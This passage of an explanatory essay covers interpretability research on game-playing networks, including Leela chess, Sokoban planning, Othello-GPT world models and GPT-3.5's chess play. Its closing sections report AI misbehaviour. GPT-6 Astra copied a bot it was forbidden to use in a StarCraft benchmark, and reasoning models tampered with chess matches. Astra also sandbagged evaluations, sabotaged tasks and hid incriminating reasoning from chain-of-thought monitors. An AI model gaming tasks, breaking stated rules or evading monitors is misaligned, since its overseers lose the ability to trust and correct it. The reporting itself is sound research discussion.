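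The late preference is also probably useful in most games, since the full network is much stronger than the readout just before it. Sandmann and colleagues do not describe how the network implements the preference. They ran the causal tests on only one network, but found forgotten puzzles in several others.

They also checked whether the search used in training would recommend the quiet moves too, because Leela's network learns to match that search's results. On the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits. The network would therefore have been trained towards the solution if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. By the rough check for learned weights, the error came from what the network had learned from other positions.

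With enough search, the complete program still plays the correct move, but it takes longer because the last layer gives that move a low prior. The same weakness may have contributed to Leela missing a forced checkmate in Zhou and Riis's test, but nobody has checked that position for it.

### How far do these accounts go?

Researchers can use the account of the Sokoban network to work out which numbers to change to redirect a box, why long paths fade, and when the agent will choose the longer of two routes. They found similar structures in four more networks trained from different random starts, so the first was not an accident. But 21 channels remain unexplained, the order in which the agent moves the boxes is still unclear, and all the networks shared one design, which suits games played on a grid.

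The network seems to plan, in the sense that Bush and colleagues use the word. It builds routes before it moves, drops those that run into walls, and acts on the ones that remain. It extends paths for several boxes at the same time, whereas AlphaGo's search adds positions to a tree one after another. The researchers have not shown that the network represents the whole board as it will look ten moves later. Someone who thinks planning requires this could reasonably decline to call it planning.

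The network also makes it harder to separate surprises that come from search from those that come from learned weights. Its results depend on how long it can compute, as is normal for a search, but nobody programmed one, and the process that benefits from the extra time is in the learned weights. Guez and colleagues knew everything about the network's design and training but could not say whether it planned. Later researchers gave a detailed answer six years afterwards, and they needed access to the network's internal activity to do so.

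Taufeeque and colleagues go further. They call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning, and say it settles whether such systems exist. There is good evidence that the network selects between routes. The claim that it has a goal depends on treating the strength of a path as a kind of value estimate. They acknowledge that this differs from an ordinary value estimate because it ignores the penalty for each step.

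For Leela, "look-ahead" is the safer term. The experiments identify a few squares and connections that carry information about a later move, in a network with about 95 million weights. They do not explain how the network finds candidate moves or why it chooses one sound move over another in a quiet position. Even in tactical positions, knowing that the look-ahead works isn't enough to predict the move. The network gave a wrong answer in each of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, where someone who had seen the look-ahead working would have expected the correct one.

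## Language models that play games, 2022 to 2026

Leela's network takes a board as input and has learned from games that both sides were trying to win. A language model starts without a board or a reward for winning. It learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and in a record of a game, the next piece is often a move. Some of these models have still played well enough to surprise people who knew how such training works.

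### How prediction turns into play

Take a record of Othello games in which every move was legal but random. For each move, the training loss is

−log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the move that came next. Suppose ten moves are legal. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 60 squares where a disc can go has a loss of log 60, or 4.09. If it spreads the probability over the ten legal moves alone, the loss is log 10, or 2.30, and no other forecast does better on average. To get there, the model has to tell legal moves from illegal ones, which depends on where the discs are. The record doesn't say where they are, so training favours any weights that help to recover the position from the moves. The developers do not specify how the weights should do this.

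If the games come from strong players, training with the same loss also teaches the model to favour the moves that strong players choose. AlphaGo's first policy network learned in much the same way, except that it received the board position as input. The model can then play by choosing the move it gives the highest probability. Because it learned to imitate, it may continue a record of weak play with more weak moves.

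A model could also predict many moves from superficial patterns, such as which squares tend to follow which, without representing anything like a board, so the score alone does not show whether it represents one.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds each square.

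In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square except the four occupied at the start. Its weights began at random, and nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from a much smaller set of championship games.

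On new games, the move the first version rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that the network was not just repeating games from its training data, the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games, and trained again. The error rate on ordinary games rose only to 0.02%.

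They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% in the seventh of the network's eight layers. A probe this flexible might compute the board state itself, but the same kind was wrong at least 25.4% of the time on an untrained network, so the trained network must have done most of the computation.

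To find out whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues changed it. They adjusted the activity x in small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want, and α sets the size of the step. They might, for example, turn one white disc black and leave the other squares alone. They repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers could otherwise restore the old board from information that the edit had missed.

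The researchers compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's highest-ranked moves. If the board had eight legal moves and the network's top eight included seven of them and one illegal move, that counted as two errors, one for the illegal move and one for the missing legal move. Across 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it.

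They repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is more impressive because such boards could not have appeared in training, so the network could not have memorised answers for them. It is strong evidence that the network's predictions depend on the board information that the probe reads.

Li and colleagues also used the same edits to compare the two versions, changing one square at a time and measuring how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the version trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares mattered in the championship version, as one would expect if it had learned something about which legal moves experts prefer.

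### "Mine" and "yours"

When linear probes failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a much simpler form in the same network. They tested whether it recorded each disc as belonging to the player about to move, rather than as black or white.

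| What the probe reports | Type of probe | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white or empty | With a hidden layer | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | 99.6% |

A short calculation shows why the choice of question matters so much. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and 0 if it belongs to the opponent, and let b be 1 if it is Black's turn and 0 if it is White's. A linear probe for "black" would calculate um + vb + c and answer "black" when the total is positive. To be right in all four cases, it would need

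- u + v + c > 0 (my disc, Black's turn, so the disc is black)
- c > 0 (your disc, White's turn, so the disc is black)
- u + c < 0 (my disc, White's turn, so the disc is white)
- v + c < 0 (your disc, Black's turn, so the disc is white)

Adding the first two lines gives u + v + 2c > 0, and adding the last two gives u + v + 2c < 0, so no choice of u, v and c works. This is the exclusive-or again, the operation behind the nim-sum. A probe with a hidden layer can compute it, which explains why Li and colleagues' second set of probes succeeded.

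The linear probe had failed because the researchers tested for black and white, the obvious categories for a spectator, while the network represented pieces as "mine" and "yours". The network has to predict moves for both sides, and "mine" and "yours" let it use the same rules on every turn. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda credited Li with making the work possible by releasing the network's weights, data and code.

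The right categories also made the board simpler to edit. Nanda and colleagues changed a square by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activity in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as Li's more elaborate method. They could also remove a disc, which left an average of 0.02 errors.

Nanda and colleagues were surprised to find that, from about move 30, the legal moves could sometimes be read from an earlier layer of the network than the full board. This became more common as the game went on. If the network works out the board and then derives the legal moves from it, the board should be readable first. One possible reason is that most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a cruder rule often works. Yet when they edited the network's internal representation of the board in such positions, its predictions still changed to match, with an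 average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. They suspect that the network has more than one way of reaching its answer.

### One board or many local rules?

In 2024 another group studied how the network gets from the moves to the board, and from the board to the next move. Neither step looked like the short procedure a programmer would write. For instance, one part of the network acted on the rule that if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to belong to the opponent. The rule is often right, and when it is wrong, later layers usually correct the error.

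For the second step, the researchers listed the 1,036 patterns of discs in a line that can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. Individual neurons in three of the layers detected 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off such a neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5% on average and hardly affected other moves. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons seem to suppress moves. The researchers thought the network was most likely a collection of independent rules of thumb, though they could not rule out a single general procedure operating alongside them.

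These findings contradict each other less than they seem to. Li's and Nanda's edits support the claim that the network represents the board and uses that representation, but they don't show how. A collection of local rules could produce it. A person would update the board after every move, but the network cannot, as Nanda and colleagues point out, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. It has to combine evidence from many moves at once, which makes partial and overlapping rules less surprising.

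A more serious challenge came from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, who asked whether such networks use the board when they learn something new. Their method gives every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trains the network briefly on a few examples. It then records how the network labels other games and repeats the process with new random labels. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same Othello board, and a network that generalises from the board should give them the same label. Vafa and colleagues measure

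R-IB = the share of pairs with the same board that get the same label

D-IB = 1 − the share of pairs with different boards that get the same label

If a network gives matching labels to 60 of 100 pairs with the same board and 90 of 100 pairs with different boards, its R-IB is 0.6 and its D-IB is 0.1. Both numbers are needed because a network that labelled everything 1 would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero.

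Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello had only a weak tendency to generalise from the board, and tended instead to group positions by their legal next moves. When learning a new task, a network would then treat two different boards as alike if they allowed the same moves.

One reply is that the network's last layers have to produce the legal moves, so brief extra training may just attach the new labels to whatever those layers already contain. The earlier layers could still hold the whole board. If so, the result is weak evidence about how the network makes its original predictions. The result is still a fair objection to calling the network's representation of the board a "world model", if that term means something the network can apply to new questions.

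More probing of the same kind would not settle the matter, because both sides already accept that the board can be read from the network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends this probing to several other language models. Researchers could learn more by damaging parts of the network. If it used one general procedure for flipping discs, damaging that procedure should cause mistakes all over the board, whereas removing a local rule should affect only a few squares. The 2024 experiments on neurons found the local pattern, but only for the step from board to moves.

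Researchers could also try to use a list of the network's local rules to predict its rare illegal moves, which should occur in positions where several of those rules fail together. The 2024 group planned an even harder test, rebuilding the network by hand from the rules they had found. If the copy made the same mistakes as the original, there would be little left for a single general procedure to explain.

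### The chess puzzle of GPT-3.5

OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, so nobody outside the company could do experiments like these on it. OpenAI released the model in September 2023 to continue a given text rather than to hold a conversation. Carlini (2023) wrote in *Playing chess with large language models* that, until that week, a machine-learning model had been good at chess only if people had explicitly designed it to play games.

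Slatton (2023) had previously tried to get chess out of GPT-4. He had hoped for a rating of about 1000, but the model lost badly to a program that looked one move ahead, even when he described the board and had the model reason in writing. The new model readily beat Stockfish at a level he put at 1700, lost respectably at a level he put at 2000, and never attempted an illegal move. He estimated its strength at about 1800. On the usual rating formula, the expected score against an opponent is

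1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the opponent's rating minus the player's. A player rated 1800 should score 64% against 1700 and 24% against 2000, which fits what he saw. A note added to *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* gives a range of 1800 to 2000 with the right prompt. These are estimates from informal tests, but they are far above the level of a beginner.

Newer models lacked this strength. In November 2024 a blogger called dynomight had 13 language models play chess against Stockfish on its lowest setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that most did about as badly as one would expect and only GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played well.

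There were several possible explanations. The model might have been trained on more or better chess games than the others. The extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot might have made the later models worse at chess. Or those models might still have had the ability to play well, but it was hard to elicit through conversation.

At first, the evidence was little more than rumour. One reader of dynomight had heard on a podcast that OpenAI had trained the model on millions of chess games, but could not remember which podcast. Other companies' models also cast doubt on the idea that chat training makes models worse at chess, because the versions without chat training were not much better at it than the chat versions.

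dynomight then tried to recover the missing ability. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarises the results. With enough work on the prompt, the chat model GPT-4o played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Two changes helped most. One was to include three examples of the task, and the other was to have the model repeat all the earlier moves before giving its own. Repeating the moves puts the model back in the position of continuing a game record, which is the form in which it would have met chess in training.

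Changing the prompt improved GPT-4o's chess without changing its weights, so the weights must already have contained most of what the better play required. This is strong evidence against the idea that chat training had destroyed the model's chess ability, but it does not explain why models from other companies stayed weak.

Training data is a good candidate for that. Willison points to a December 2023 paper in which OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data included chess games in standard notation, all between players rated 1800 or higher. A model that imitates such players might play at roughly their level. However, the disclosure does not establish that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from the same games. The 1800 threshold matches estimates of that model's strength, but this is weak evidence at best because the ratings may come from different scales.

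Much of the puzzle arose because OpenAI had not disclosed which games were in the training data, how many there were, or what further training each model had received. OpenAI itself could look these things up. Someone there had chosen to include chess games in GPT-4's data and to filter them by rating, so the company had at least some reason to expect its models to play chess. It is less clear whether OpenAI knew how well GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played. According to Willison, OpenAI described the model only as having capabilities similar to those of GPT-3-era models.

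OpenAI could also have tested the training-data explanation directly, by training a model without the chess games and comparing it with the original. Neither that comparison nor a list of the training games would have shown how the network keeps track of the pieces or chooses between two reasonable moves, and nobody has published an account of this for the model.

### A borrowed StarCraft bot

In 2025 researchers found that some reasoning models (language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering) tampered with a chess match instead of trying to win by playing. The models in such tests can use files and programs as well as make moves, so they can do things that no chess program could.

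In StarSkirmish, a benchmark created by Kai McPheeters, language models write bots that play the 1998 strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. The bots then play against each other and against bots written by people. Playtech's *GPT-6 Astra nu a reușit să bată oamenii la StarCraft* describes two formats. In the original, a model has an hour to write its bot, play practice matches and study the records. The longer format, Hillclimb, has no one-hour limit, and the models try to work their way up through five levels of opponents. Stardust, written by Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen in 2020, is the strongest human-made bot and sets the benchmark's 100-point mark. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost the same in the original format, both below 100.

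On 2 October 2026, during a Hillclimb run, Astra downloaded a copy of Stardust and, Playtech reports, began using it in place of its own bot. McPheeters wrote on X that Astra had "just cheated" and that he was restoring its earlier code so that it could continue without the copied material. La Nación's *Pusieron a un bot de GPT-6 Astra a jugar al StarCraft* (2026), which reproduces his posts, adds that Astra then defeated the high-level bots and had only one, Pluto, left to beat.

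This was specification gaming, but unlike CoastRunners, whose scoring had no rule against circling in a lagoon, McPheeters had foreseen this possibility and forbidden it. Bauer reports in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot* that the models were allowed to practise against established bots but were explicitly forbidden to read their source code. Evidently, nothing stopped a model from downloading the code.

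By the rough check for the game or simulator, the contest was partly responsible, because any competitor who cared only about winning would benefit from copying Stardust. People did something similar in 2018, when slightly altered copies of Nielsen's previous bot flooded tournaments. For that reason, his licence forbids anyone to enter modified copies of Stardust in StarCraft AI competitions without his written consent.

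The Q\*bert agent had been rewarded in training for points in Q\*bert, which is enough to explain why it used the bug. Astra's reason for breaking the rule is less clear. There is no report that StarSkirmish results were used to train it, so a tendency to take forbidden shortcuts would have to come from earlier training on other tasks. Adnkronos' *GPT-6 Astra perde a StarCraft e, per vincere, decide di barare* presents the case as part of a wider pattern. It cites OpenAI agents that could not get the data they needed from a United Nations website and turned to Google's XSS Game, a teaching tool about security flaws in websites, to reach their goal.

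McPheeters wrote that Astra "got frustrated" by its strong opponents, but Playtech rightly objects that there is no evidence of this. The losses did come before the download, but that would also be true if the model had run out of other ways to improve its bot. The rule may also have had little influence by that stage of a long run, or the model may have treated running a copy as different from reading the source code.

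McPheeters could test these explanations by restarting the run many times from just before the download, repeating the rule in some runs and giving Astra weaker opponents in others. If a reminder nearly always prevented the download, the rule had probably lost its influence on Astra. If the download happened just as often against weak opponents, losing was not the cause. One run is not enough to tell whether the behaviour is common, or whether Astra is more prone to it than Claude.

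### Does the written reasoning explain the move?

A reasoning model writes a *chain of thought* before it acts, a kind of evidence that AlphaGo and the Atari agents did not provide. This text may not accurately explain the move, even though it reads like an explanation.

The reasoning a model writes before a move is probably sometimes part of the explanation for that move. A model that writes "if the knight takes, the queen recaptures" can use that sentence when it chooses its move, much as a person uses notes. A researcher can check this by changing the sentence to say that nothing can recapture and letting the model continue. If the model now takes with the knight, the text affected its choice. If it plays the same move as before, the sentence may not have influenced the decision. The logic is the same as in activation patching, except that the researcher edits words instead of internal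 activity.

The Atari agents that read their answers from a row of dots could not be asked what they had relied on. With a reasoning model, researchers can plant a cue and check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. For example, they could give the model a chess puzzle with the solution hidden in a file name. If the model solves the puzzle only when the hint is present, but its reasoning discusses only chess, the reasoning has left out the real cause.

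The chess puzzle of 2023 had already shown that good moves and written reasoning do not always occur together. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played at a rating of about 1800 by continuing a list of moves, without writing any reasoning. GPT-4 reasoned in writing for Slatton and still lost badly. Even where the written reasoning does influence the move, it does not explain how the network came to write it or why the network considered a particular piece, such as a knight.

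OpenAI relies on such text to monitor its models. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-authored a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile". The company's findings about GPT-6 Astra support the claim of fragility. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports that monitoring worked significantly less well for Astra than for Sol at most output lengths.

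These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do, not how often it does it unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra is better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. If the flags depended partly on what the model wrote in its reasoning, however, Astra may have received fewer partly because its reasoning revealed less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

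In the StarCraft case, if Astra had mentioned the ban in its reasoning before the download and then dismissed it, that would be good evidence that it had not simply lost track of the rule. The absence of any mention would be weak evidence either way, because Astra is known to leave incriminating things out of its reasoning.

Some of the computation may never appear in the text. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that can pass activity through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next word. Several safety experts told the magazine that their main worry was that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. They were less concerned that the loops made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Researchers found the Sokoban network's plans without any written reasoning, but they had access to its weights,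 and the game has only a few kinds of object.
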